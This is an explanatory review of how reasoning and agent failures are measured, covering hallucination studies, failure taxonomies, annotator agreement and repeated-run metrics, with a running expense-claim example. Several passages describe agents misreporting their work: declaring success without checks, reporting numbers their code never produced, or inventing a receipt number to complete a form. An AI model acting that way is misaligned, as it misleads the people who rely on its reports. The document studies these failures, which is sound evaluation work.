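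Giving the models relevant text helped much more, with an average gain of 0.41. The gain was between 0.51 and 0.93 on HotpotQA, where the answer depends on particular facts, and close to zero on ARC. This is a best case, because Advani supplied text already known to be relevant instead of having the models search for it. The gains of 0.23 to 0.43 on school mathematics are harder to interpret. Such problems don't normally require looking anything up, so the added text may have contained part of the solution.

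Advani attributes the harm from self-review to "pseudo-reflection", in which a small model writes text that resembles a critique but introduces new errors. As evidence, Advani cites that after self-critique, invented information rose from 25.2% to 27.2% of flawed steps and unsupported leaps from 14.3% to 16.7%. But when calculation errors make up a smaller share of flawed steps, as they did here, the combined share of the other error types must rise even if the model invents nothing new. The overall scores show that self-review did harm, but these percentages don't establish that pseudo-reflection was the cause.

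### How false steps start and persist

One proposed cause is that a model makes a false claim early and then strengthens it through reflection. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 1,515 questions about the technical documents that define internet standards, where every claim could be checked. Traces that led to correct answers contained 4.4 explicit reflections on average. Traces that led to false answers contained 9.3 when the question was sound and 7.1 when it included false statements, and they had about one and a half to two times as many hedging words, such as "perhaps".

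These counts alone don't show that reflection causes errors. A hard question could make a model both hesitate more and answer wrongly. Trace length also affects the counts, since traces with false answers to sound questions had 53 claims each, compared with 37 for correct answers. Per claim, the model reflected about one and a half times as often in both groups of false answers as in the correct ones.

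Lu and colleagues also tested more directly how false claims persist, by correcting a claim in the middle of a trace and letting the model continue. The model accepted 71.8% of the corrections, but only 22.5% led it to abandon the false answer. Early corrections had more effect than late ones. In some failed cases, the model rejected the correction and then introduced new errors.

Noticing a false statement did not always prevent a false answer either. When questions contained about three planted errors each, the model corrected or rejected almost three-quarters of them in the traces that led to false answers. It still tried to justify the question's premise and added about five false statements of its own per trace. An expense agent might do the same if a claimant writes on the form that small taxi fares need no review. It could notice that the policy has no such exemption, assume that a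 manager must have agreed to one, and approve the claim.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for signs of plausible but false reasoning inside a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They estimated the depth of reasoning at each step from how much the model's predictions changed across its later layers. In false traces, this measure fluctuated more at the start, and later steps gave more attention to earlier steps with abnormal scores. Sun and colleagues blame training that rewards only the final answer, because a model can earn that reward with unsound intermediate steps. When they added a reward for individual steps, accuracy improved, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

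#### Facts that a model can state correctly elsewhere

A model may also misstate a fact that it gets right when asked separately. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-4B on 2,500 problems. For each wrong answer, a stronger model located the false step and classified it as either contradicting the context or misstating a fact. For each misstated fact, the stronger model also wrote a separate question, which the small model answered without the surrounding reasoning.

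The small model answered the separate question correctly in nearly 70% of all hallucination cases. The other hallucinations contradicted the context or involved facts the model had not learned. Song and colleagues saw something similar when a model miscalculated an average during a long run but got it right when given only the list of numbers.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding reasoning misled the model, but a random error would look the same. A model that misstates a fact one time in five, whatever the context, will usually state it correctly when asked again. A tester can separate the two explanations by asking the question several times with the earlier reasoning and several times without it. The remedy for the expense agent depends on which explanation is right. If the agent states rule 3 correctly on request but misquotes it in long runs, it needs to be given the text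 of the rule when it decides, and further training on the policy would do little.

Hu and colleagues instead changed the training, giving more credit to steps that agreed with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Average scores on mathematics and hallucination tests rose by 1.8% over the baseline. This method can reduce occasional slips, but it may reinforce a false claim that the model makes in every attempt.

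#### Facts altered to meet a requirement

A strict requirement can also lead a model to alter facts. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (January 2026), Niimi asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, where much of the important work appears at conferences. The models could not search, had to fill in every field, and could not say that they did not know enough articles.

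With reasoning off or at its lowest setting, 66 to 75% of the entries broke the requirement to list only journal articles, mostly because they were conference papers, but the details were largely accurate. With reasoning on, only 13 to 26% broke it, but 11 to 13% of the entries were real papers with altered details, such as a conference paper listed under a journal that never published it, and another 11 to 12% did not exist. Overall accuracy rose slightly for GPT-5.2 and fell for Gemini.

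A company could create the same pressure by requiring its expense agent to enter a receipt number before it can approve a claim. The agent might then invent a number for the employee's 18-euro ride, which needs no receipt. If an agent must complete every field of a form or checklist before it can give the final label, the fields should accept "none" and "not found", and software should check any number entered against the case file.

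### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

The evidence conflicts, partly because researchers have made different comparisons. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, May 2025) compared reasoning models, which write long reasoning before they answer, with ordinary versions on factual questions. Models trained first on examples of long reasoning and then with rewards for correct answers did better than the ordinary versions. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 answered 28.5% of the questions in one hard test correctly, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Models trained with only one of these two stages mostly did worse. One trained only with rewards fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA, an easier test.

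These results measure accuracy, which is not quite the same as hallucination. Some models repeated themselves until they ran out of space, and a missing answer counts as wrong even though it asserts nothing false. The models also differed in their training data, so the number of stages may not have caused the differences in accuracy. The January 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* described growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but noted that researchers still disagree about models with both stages.

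*PhantomBench*, from June 2026, tests models at the limits of their knowledge. Reasoning models hallucinated more than other models overall, although they more often declined to answer when asked whether something existed. But more reasoning did not increase the hallucination rate, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. So how reasoning models are built may matter more than how long they reason.

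Testing the same model with reasoning on and off keeps differences in training from affecting the comparison. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models on the TriviaQA questions in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (July 2026). The table gives the results as shares of all questions.

| Model | Right only with reasoning | Right only without reasoning |
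|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.2% | 6.3% |

Reasoning helped every model overall, but with it the 8B model got 14% of the questions it had answered correctly without reasoning wrong. Wang and colleagues call these errors "thinking-induced hallucination". Some of them may be ordinary variation, since two runs without reasoning would also give different answers to some questions. In many of the reasoning traces that led to these errors, the model expressed doubt and revised its answer, much as in the harmful self-corrections described earlier.

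By October 2026, the central claim of a trade-off remained unproven. Yu and colleagues looked for studies in which one specific change improved reasoning (R) and reduced factual reliability (F) under otherwise equal conditions:

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F,

where each δ is the smallest change that matters, fixed in advance. None of the 58 sources they reviewed met this standard. They stress that this leaves the question open and does not show that reasoning is harmless.

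Most of these tests ask a model to recall facts, but an agent that applies written rules can look up what it needs, so the results are only a rough guide to rule-based classification. A company can test how reasoning affects its own agent by running the same cases with reasoning on and off and counting the labels that change in each direction.

### Why a convincing explanation cannot certify a label

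An explanation is evidence for a label only if the agent would be less likely to write it for a wrong one. Suppose an expense agent is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer finds its explanation convincing for 95% of its right labels and 90% of its wrong ones. After reading a convincing explanation, the reviewer should raise the chance that the label is right only from 90% to about 90.5%:

0.90 × 0.95 / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.905.

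Fluent models can write a plausible case for many wrong labels, so the real gain may often be this small.

An explanation can support the wrong label even when all its premises are true. The expense agent could write that the receipt is missing, that the 20-euro exception applies, that 18 euros is below the 500-euro limit, and that it therefore approves the claim. Each premise is true, but the agent has left out rule 3. A reviewer who checks only the explanation will find no false premise, and will notice the omission only by going back to the policy.

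Signs of confidence don't reliably show whether a model's reasoning steps are true. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) reports that even the most faithful of four publicly released models invented about one in seven of its claims. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it repeats a task, varied little between models whose rates of invention differed several-fold. Semantic entropy was the best of seven detection methods that Lu and colleagues tried, with 79% accuracy, but it could take up to two hours for a text of about 1,000 tokens. Such methods detect disagreement between attempts, so they can miss a false claim that the model repeats every time.

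A reviewer can confirm that a label is correct by deriving it again from the policy and the case file. For the taxi claim, this means confirming the text of each rule, checking the file for the amount, the claimant's status and the absence of a receipt, and applying the rules in order. An explanation that quotes the clauses and gives the location of each fact makes this faster. If the explanation is true, complete and valid, it proves that the label is correct, even if the agent wrote it afterwards to defend a guess. But in that case it would be little help in predicting how the agent will decide the next claim.

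## How failure categories are built from traces

Re-deriving a label from the policy shows whether an agent was wrong, but someone has to read the trace to learn why. To count the reasons across many runs, researchers use a failure taxonomy, a defined list of categories with rules for assigning traces to them. The counts depend on the wording of those rules, who applies them, and which runs are included.

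### From free descriptions to definitions

Researchers often derive the categories from the traces instead of starting with a checklist, an approach that social scientists call grounded theory. The full procedure has seven steps.

1. Sample runs across tasks and models.
2. Describe in free text what went wrong in each run.
3. Group similar descriptions.
4. Define each group, stating what counts and what does not.
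5. Have two people label the same traces independently.
6. Compare their labels, revise the unclear definitions and label again.
7. Have a model label the remaining traces, after checking its labels against people's.

Suppose readers describe three failed runs of the expense agent as "never looked at the amount", "never opened the claimant's record" and "rejected it for the missing receipt". The first two belong together as premature decisions. The third is ambiguous because the agent may never have checked the 20-euro exception, or may have checked it and misread the fare. Someone has to reread that trace to find out.

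In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to agents that carry out whole research projects. Their experts read traces until they stopped finding new kinds of failure. This stopping rule works best for common failures. If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, a random sample of 50 runs has a 36% chance of missing it, and a sample of 150 has a 5% chance.

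A language model can write the free descriptions too. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, gave each failed run in a sample to a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.7, which described the root cause in one sentence. The researchers then grouped the sentences, merged near-duplicates, and defined each category by a short decision procedure with a list of exclusions.

The exclusions matter because the same trace can seem to fit more than one category. Shi and colleagues code an "unverified claim" when an agent declares a task finished without running an available check. They code a "false success claim" when the agent ran its own check and the check passed, but the answer was still wrong. When they narrowed the definition of a false success claim, cases could move into the "unverified claim" category. A category can therefore become more frequent because the definition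 of a similar category changed.

A taxonomy also needs a residual category for failures that don't fit any of the others. Without one, annotators have to force an odd case into the nearest definition. Xie and colleagues, who tested agents with difficult simulated users, sorted failures into six categories and a residual one.

### The customs study that names all three failures

Yang and colleagues list premature decisions, unnecessary self-correction and reasoning hallucination as failure modes, based on case studies without the later steps of this procedure. They ran six open-source agent frameworks on all 632 products and tested three commercial agents by hand on 49 of them. Gemini Deep Research got 20 of the 49 right, Manus 15 and Grok DeepSearch 13, while two open-source agents each got 21 right on the same products.

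The commercial agents therefore produced 99 wrong answers. Yang and colleagues could have sorted and counted these, but they published examples instead, including comparisons of four agents on two products.

| Agent | Forklift safety cage | Industrial shock absorber |
|---|---|---|
| SmolAgents | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini Deep Research | Unnecessary self-correction | Information misprocessing |
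| Grok DeepSearch | Reasoning hallucination | Premature decision |
| Manus | Information misprocessing | Information misprocessing |

In the hallucination, Manus treated the cage, a passive steel structure, as a working machine and its four wheels as the chassis of a vehicle. For the shock absorber, Grok DeepSearch correctly identified that the device only absorbs energy, then classified it as an ordinary metal fitting without considering the chapter on machinery. Yang and colleagues call this a premature decision, but it would fit equally well under "wrong rule application", another of their six categories. The sixth category is lack of domain knowledge.

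Yang and colleagues don't report how often each of the six categories occurs or how well annotators agreed. They count only coarser kinds of error, such as expired codes. Their "hallucination" count covers nonexistent codes, not false reasoning steps. They attribute the commercial agents' lower scores to premature decisions and misprocessed information, but two or three examples are too few to support that comparison.

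Some individual labels are also doubtful. One product was a box of gloves with "nitrile" in its title and "PVC" in its list of materials. The agent followed the title and chose a code for rubber, but its trace also included the rule that PVC gloves belong with plastics. Yang and colleagues attribute the error to a lack of domain knowledge, although the agent had the relevant rule and had to choose between conflicting product details.

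The paper's main example of a premature decision is a PU leather camera case, which the agent assumed from the start belonged under heading 42.02. That heading lists camera cases by name, so the agent may have been right and the gold label wrong. A wrong gold label can cause a correct run to be counted as a failure and assigned a failure category.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators can agree often even if they understand a category differently. Suppose they read the same 100 traces of the expense agent and mark whether each contains a premature decision.

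| | Annotator B: yes | Annotator B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Annotator A: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 traces, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.85. Annotator A says "yes" 30% of the time and annotator B 25%. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would both have said "yes" with probability 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 and both "no" with probability 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. The chance agreement, pₑ, is the sum of these, 0.60. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

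κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625.

Kappa falls sharply when a failure is rare. If the annotators had both said "yes" to 2 traces and both "no" to 83, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still have agreed on 85% of traces. Chance agreement would rise to about 0.83, and kappa would be 0.13.

*ToolFailBench* (2026), which classifies mistakes in tool use, reports low kappas for its rare labels and attributes them mainly to this effect. That explanation is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't make the rare labels trustworthy. In the example with 2 shared positives, at least one annotator saw a premature decision in 17 traces, but both saw one in only 2 of those. The four counts show this disagreement directly, while the 85% agreement and the kappa of 0.13 do not.

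Agreement figures also do not determine which label to use when annotators differ. In the original example, 35 traces contain a premature decision if one annotator's "yes" is enough, but only 20 do if both must say "yes", so the failure rate could be reported as 35% or 20%.

### MAST and its use on IT-operations agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues provided an early model for this kind of work in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They applied grounded theory to 150 traces from systems of cooperating agents and produced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes covering system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result.

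The annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, but on only 15 traces over three rounds. A failure mode that occurs in 5% of runs would appear, on average, in fewer than one of those 15 traces, so the result is weak evidence of agreement on the rarer modes. A language model that applied the same definitions agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.77.

Many later studies use MAST, though its categories do not fit every agent. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies it to agents that can consult a stronger model, and notes that several of its modes can occur only where agents communicate. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each hold private information, and compares its failure categories with MAST's. Some of them have no equivalent in MAST, and the new list lacks some MAST modes, such as a reset conversation.

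MAST's mode for ignoring another agent's input doesn't apply to an expense agent working alone. MAST also has no mode for changing a right answer to a wrong one, so a company that counted only MAST modes could miss harmful self-corrections.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs in which agents looked for the causes of faults in computer systems. It included successful runs, so they can be compared with the failed ones. The table combines its figures with those from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) for the same three models. Mean recall is the average share of the true causes that the agent found.

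| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Mean recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Incorrect verification in failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Incorrect verification in successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |

Incorrect verification was 4.7 times as common in Gemini's failed runs as in its successful ones, but only about 1.9 times as common for Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS. It therefore predicted failure less well in the two models that showed it more often. Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure and later list it among the flaws from which agents can recover. Both descriptions fit Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS, because incorrect verification was more common in their failed runs but also appeared in many of their successful ones.

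Some apparent failures turned out to be part of normal work. Kimi K2 repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs. Engineers also query the same measurement repeatedly to check whether a service has recovered. In a study limited to failed runs, such as *Ask Your Advisor*, this repetition could easily look like a cause of failure.

Even a large difference between failed and successful runs does not establish a cause, because a difficult fault may make an agent both verify badly and miss the answer. A fairer comparison would use failed and successful runs on the same fault. A stronger test would correct the verification step and rerun the steps after it.

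### What later taxonomies changed

MAST records whether a failure mode occurs in a run, and *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) also records where it occurs. Four annotators with experience in software went through 148 traces from a research agent and a coding agent. For each error they noted the category, the step, the evidence and the likely impact.

They found 841 errors, or 5.7 per trace, in 575 of 1,987 recorded steps. In one step, the agent wrote that it would now call a search agent, but its code just printed the task. A reader who saw only the final answer could not have known this.

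Language models from early 2025 had trouble locating errors. The best one tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when it had to get both the category and the location right. Current models may do much better. The error frequencies in TRAIL require caution because Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors.

Shi and colleagues had two separate panels of three annotators label 182 failed runs. The annotators made yes-or-no decisions on 18 candidate categories and had to cite evidence from the trace. Kappa between the panels was 0.66 when pooled over all categories. Shi and colleagues dropped the six categories with a kappa below 0.5 from their main results.

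The dropped categories include "premature termination" and "rule inference error". Premature termination, which one panel never used, means that the run ends after the agent announces its next action but before it acts, so the category does not cover premature decisions. A rule inference error occurs when an agent misunderstands or misapplies a rule. Dropping unreliable categories makes the remaining figures more trustworthy, but it can remove the failures that matter most for a particular task.

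Shi and colleagues made gold labels for testing a model annotator by counting a failure as present if at least one human annotator had marked it. This union rule suits failures that are easy to miss in a long trace, since one annotator who can quote the passage can outweigh others who overlooked it. But the rule also keeps every annotator's false alarms. If two annotators each wrongly flag 5% of clean traces, independently of each other, the union flags almost 10%.

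Fei and colleagues tested each of eight combinations of model and software on 100 research tasks. They classified 45 failure patterns by the stage of research where each appears and by its root cause. Using both helps because one cause can produce different symptoms. For example, an agent that does not check its work may report a number its code never produced, or describe a method it never ran.

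Three experts labelled a sample of 50 runs, revised the definitions, and reached a kappa of 0.85 in the fifth round. If they used the same 50 runs each time, part of that agreement comes from having already discussed the difficult cases. People who see the definitions for the first time would probably agree less.

The table compares the three taxonomies that report kappas.

| Taxonomy | Categories | Runs used to measure human agreement | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
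|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | 14 | 15 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Harbor-Index | 18, later 12 | 182 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Research agents | 45 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The lowest human agreement, 0.66, comes from the largest sample, labelled by two panels that had not worked together. The high figures come from groups that refined the definitions between rounds, so they show what agreement is possible after training. A company that gave written definitions to new staff could expect agreement closer to 0.66.

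### When a model labels the traces

Researchers usually rely on a model annotator to go from labeling a few dozen traces to labeling thousands. The model's agreement with experts seems to depend heavily on what it can inspect. Fei and colleagues compared a single model call that read only the transcript with an agent that could also open the code, logs and data files. Agreement with the experts was a kappa of 0.53 for the single call and 0.75 for the agent. The agent also had a stricter rubric and had to support each finding with evidence such as a line number, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

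An agent with good average agreement can still count a rare failure poorly. This agent's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it reports a given pattern in about 4% of the runs that do not contain it and in 81% of the runs that do. Suppose a pattern occurs in 20 of 1,000 runs and these average rates apply to it. The agent would find 16 of the 20 and add about 42 false reports, so almost three-quarters of its reports would be wrong.

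Shi and colleagues spent 14 rounds tuning the instructions of their model annotator, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It worked best when it saw all the category definitions together and chose at most three categories. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each category took 12 times as many calls and gave worse results. They tuned and tested the annotator on the same 182 runs, so its kappa on new traces may be even lower than the 0.51 they measured.

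Shi and colleagues then applied it to about 6,000 runs. Its kappa with the human labels exceeded 0.5 for six of the 12 categories. The mean for those six was 0.61, which they describe as essentially matching the human figure of 0.71. That is generous, especially since they chose the six for their high agreement.

Two model annotators may also disagree. In BenchTrace, their agreement on the failure mode ranged from a kappa of 0.23 to 0.64. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that models given the same inputs and failure definitions could attribute a failure to different causes. Those models were given only the final response and the correct answer, and a run that never finished properly can look acceptable on that evidence.

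High agreement between models would not show that their labels are correct, because the models can share a mistaken reading of a definition. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes another labelling task in which two frontier models from different companies gave identical labels to 67 of 90 items, for a kappa of 0.60. That was three times the agreement between the two human annotators. The kappas between the five models tested and the professional annotators were only 0.17 to 0.26. The study recommends using fewer labels, phrasing criteria as checkable conditions, and measuring human agreement before scoring a model against the labels.

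A program is more consistent than a model but can be too literal. *ToolFailBench* combined fixed rules with two model judges. The rules could record a failure when an agent used the right value from a tool but phrased it differently from the expected text. The two models jointly overruled the rules in 8.4% of judgements. For expense claims, a program could reliably check whether the agent opened the claimant's record, but a person or a model would have to judge whether the agent understood it.

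### Several failures and the decisive one

A failed run often contains several errors, so annotators must choose how to count them. Suppose that of 100 failed runs, 60 have a premature decision and 50 have a reasoning hallucination, including 10 that have both. If annotators record every failure, the shares are 60% and 50%. If they must pick one per run, the split is 60 to 40 or 50 to 50, depending on which failure they choose for the 10 runs with both.

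The number of failures counted per run depends on the taxonomy as well as the agent, because a finer list usually yields more failures from the same trace. The rates published by Fei and colleagues imply that their experts found roughly 11 of the 45 patterns in an average run. Sebin and colleagues describe Gemini 3 Flash's failures as isolated, but its failed runs averaged 2.6 of MAST's 14 modes. These averages are comparable only within one taxonomy.

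Many researchers look for a single cause of each failed run, usually the earliest decisive error, meaning the first error whose correction would have made the run succeed. The RuleTrek study sorted failed runs by this error. To establish that an error is decisive, someone has to correct the step and let the agent continue. Because agents vary between runs, one successful continuation is not enough, and the tester has to compare success rates with and without the correction.

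Sometimes no single error is decisive. On the contractor's 18-euro taxi ride, the expense agent might misread the claimant as an employee and also invent an exemption for small claims. Either mistake alone leads to "approve", so if the tester corrects only one, the label is still wrong and neither error passes the test. An annotator who has to name one cause will probably choose the error that comes first, even though coming first doesn't make it the cause.

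An audit in October 2026 found that a trivial rule identified the labelled error step in 310 of 311 runs of one system. A model could match such labels just as well without understanding the failures, and would then be of little use on a system whose errors occurred at other steps. Tests of how well a model locates errors should therefore first report how well simple rules do, such as always naming the first step or the most common error step.

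To avoid some of this guesswork, Xie and colleagues compared an agent's runs on the same task with a difficult simulated user and with a cooperative one, and coded the decision that changed. They excluded failures caused by missing information or by the scoring, which left errors that the agent could have avoided.

### What annotators know about the outcome

An annotator who knows that a run failed will look for a reason, and may fault a step that would seem acceptable in a successful run. Some definitions build in this bias. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* describes incorrect verification as wrongly validating erroneous output, so a careless check of the final answer counts only if the answer is wrong. Part of the large difference in incorrect verification between failed and successful runs may therefore come from the definition.

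The categories in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* have the same problem. A model annotator sees the correct answer and sorts right and wrong answers separately. Right answers can be labeled "no failure" or "hollow convergence", meaning the reasoning is incomplete or impossible to verify. Only wrong answers can receive the label for accepting a false premise. If a model invented a rule that sends small claims to a manager, the error would therefore get one label when "refer" happened to be the right answer and another when it was wrong.

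Hiding the outcome from annotators is practical for rule-based tasks because they need only the policy, the case file and the trace to see, for example, that the agent skipped an amount or misquoted a rule. The gold label can stay hidden until they have marked these errors in the trace, and a program can then add whether each answer was right.

Annotators can also waste effort on runs that were wrongly marked as failures. When people reviewed the hardest candidate tasks for Harbor-Index, they rejected about a third as broken. For several tasks, all 16 combinations of model and software gave the same answer, and the reference answer was wrong. A sample of failures on hard tasks will contain many such cases, so annotators need to check the reference answer before they assign a cause.

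### Coding rules for the three failures

The following rules combine the definitions and exclusions of the studies above. Nobody has yet measured how well annotators agree when using them.

| Failure | Code it when | Evidence to record | Do not code it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature decision | The agent chose to answer while a rule or fact that could still change the label was unchecked | The answer, the unchecked item, and a value of that item that would change the label | A limit ended the run, the item could no longer matter, or the agent checked it and misread it |
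| Unnecessary self-correction | The agent reached the right label, then reopened it | The earlier label, the passage that reopens it, and the final label | The earlier label was a working guess with checks still to come, or the trace shows only the final label |
| Reasoning hallucination | The agent asserted a false rule or fact, or drew a conclusion that does not follow | The false step, and the clause, fact or premises that expose it | The agent marked the statement as a guess, rejected it later, or chose a reading that the policy allows |

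As in AlphaDiana, a decision counts as premature only if an obligation is still unresolved, whether the label is right or wrong. The category also adopts Zhou and colleagues' exclusion for answers that open with their conclusion.

To identify unnecessary self-correction, annotators should mark every point where the agent changes or reconsiders a label, without looking at the gold label. A program can then find the cases where the earlier label was right and flag those that ended in a wrong label as harmful. Annotators should also note whether a new fact or rule prompted the agent to reconsider. An agent that reconsiders "refer" because a tool returned a corrected record has behaved more sensibly than one that reconsiders it because the fare seems small, even if both end up wrong.

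For a reasoning hallucination, the annotator should also record whether it is a misquoted rule, a misread fact or an invalid inference. Leaving out a rule is not a hallucination by itself. But if the expense agent never opens the claimant's record and writes "no other rule applies", it has skipped a check and asserted something false about the contractor's claim. The annotator should record both failures.

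None of the three codes covers unfaithful reasoning, which a reader cannot establish from a single trace. The scheme also needs the codes "other" and "cannot tell". *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) suggests a useful distinction between an agent that never received the information it needed and one that overlooked it. If a search tool cut off the text of rule 1 before the exception, the developer has to fix the tool, whatever the agent did next.

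Two people should try the rules on a mixture of failed and successful runs, revise them, and then label a fresh set of traces that neither has seen. For each code, they should publish how many traces both of them gave the code, how many only the first did, how many only the second did, and how many neither did. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, 100 fresh traces will include only about five cases, so studying rare failures requires several hundred traces or a sample that deliberately includes more of the suspicious ones. They can use a deliberate sample to measure agreement, but they need a random one to estimate the failure rate.

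## Measuring reliability beyond accuracy

Coding rules classify individual traces. To compare two agents, or two versions of one agent, a company has to turn the codes into rates. It also has to know whether an agent that labels a case correctly once would do so again.

### A rate for each failure

The natural measure of premature decisions is the share of runs in which the agent answered while an unchecked condition could still change the label. If a program can apply the policy, it can identify these runs by finding the facts that the agent never opened in the log of tool calls and testing whether any of their possible values would change the label. In the example of the 18-euro taxi ride without a receipt, a run counts as premature if the agent answered without opening the claimant's record, because the label would be "approve" for an employee and "refer" for a contractor.

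This rate takes little work to collect. Someone encodes the policy once, and the log only has to include what the agent opened and what the tools returned. But the program counts a record as checked once the agent opens it, even if the agent then ignores it. If the whole case file is in the prompt, the log can't show which records the agent checked, so the agent has to write down its finding for each condition.

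Measuring self-correction requires two rates: the share of right labels that a review makes wrong and the share of wrong labels that it corrects. Calculating them requires the gold label and the agent's label before and after the review. Agents often don't record the earlier label, so the harness should prompt for a provisional one, which adds only a line to each run. Stating a label may make the agent less likely to change it, so a tester should also run some cases without the prompt.

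The main difficulty is finding enough wrong labels. When the agent with 90% accuracy reviewed its labels, it broke 45 of 900 right ones and fixed 30 of 100 wrong ones. The 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points for the share of right labels broken, but about nine points for the share of wrong labels fixed.

The failure rate for reasoning is the share of right labels that the agent reached through a false step. To measure it, a careful reader needs the full written reasoning, the policy and the case file. At ten minutes per trace, 300 traces take 50 hours. The reader must also decide whether the label depends on the false step. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces how the steps in a model's reasoning depend on one another. It found that 79.6% of false steps had no connection to the final answer, 14.4% led to a wrong answer and 6.0% supported a right one. Counting every right label with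 a false step in its trace would therefore greatly overstate how many depend on one.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often agents commit violations while completing tasks on τ-bench, a test in which they serve the customers of an airline and an online shop. GPT-5 judged each run for six kinds of violation, such as misstating the policy, breaking it, or reporting data that no tool had returned. Depending on the model and the setting, 27 to 78% of successful runs had at least one violation. In the shop, Mistral Large 3 completed 68% of its tasks and Kimi K2 Thinking 61%. When only runs without violations are counted, Mistral Large 3 drops to 16% and Kimi K2 Thinking to 27%, which reverses their order.

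The team read all 131 flagged successes from the airline and confirmed 94 to 95% of them. They checked only flagged runs, so the results don't show how many violations the judge missed. The method also uses only actions and messages. Cao and colleagues note that it cannot find a flawed inference behind a correct outcome, and that logging the agent's reasoning would help but would take more time and tokens.

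### Repeated runs and pass^k

A single run per case cannot separate a lucky success from a dependable one. In 2024, τ-bench introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same case. If the chance of success on a case is p and the attempts are independent, pass^k for that case is pᵏ. The score for a test is the average over its cases. Pass@k is a different measure, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

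In practice nobody knows p. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the usual estimate. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that labels a claim correctly in nine of ten runs has a pass^5 of 126/252, or 0.5, because half of all possible sets of five runs include the failure.

Suppose three agents each label 90% of expense claims correctly, but their errors are distributed differently. The table shows the results when each agent labels every claim five times.

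| Pattern of errors | All five right (pass^5) | At least three right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim succeeds with chance 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.991 | over 0.999 |
| Half always succeed, half succeed with chance 0.8 | 0.664 | 0.971 | over 0.999 |
| A fixed tenth always fails | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Agents with the same 90% accuracy can differ in pass^5, the average chance of classifying a claim correctly in all five independent runs. If an agent has a 90% chance of being right on every claim, its pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If it is always right on half the claims and has an 80% chance of being right on each of the rest, its pass^5 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 66%. If it is always right on 90% of claims and always wrong on the rest, its pass^5 is 90%. The first agent has the lowest pass^5 possible at this accuracy, because differences between claims can only raise it.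 *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows this in general.

The first agent can mislabel any claim, and an employee who resubmits a claim may get a different answer. Running each claim five times and taking the majority label would remove most of the errors, but the runs would disagree on about 41% of claims, far too many to send to a manager.

The second agent is reliable on half of the claims and unstable on the rest. Voting helps here too, but the company would gain more from learning what the unstable claims have in common. If they are the claims that depend on an exception, the company can send only those for review.

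Repeated runs don't help catch the third agent's errors, despite its high pass^5. If it gives the same wrong label every time, the runs agree and nothing signals a mistake. Only a comparison with gold labels reveals these errors. Once the company knows that the tenth of claims the agent gets wrong consists of, say, contractors' claims, it can give those to a person and trust the agent with the rest.

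A higher pass^k therefore doesn't always mean that an agent's errors are easier to manage. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none, which shows directly whether it fails consistently. The pass^k score also doesn't measure the chance that an agent labels five different claims correctly. If the claims are drawn at random, that chance is 59% for each of the three agents.

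### What repeated tests have found

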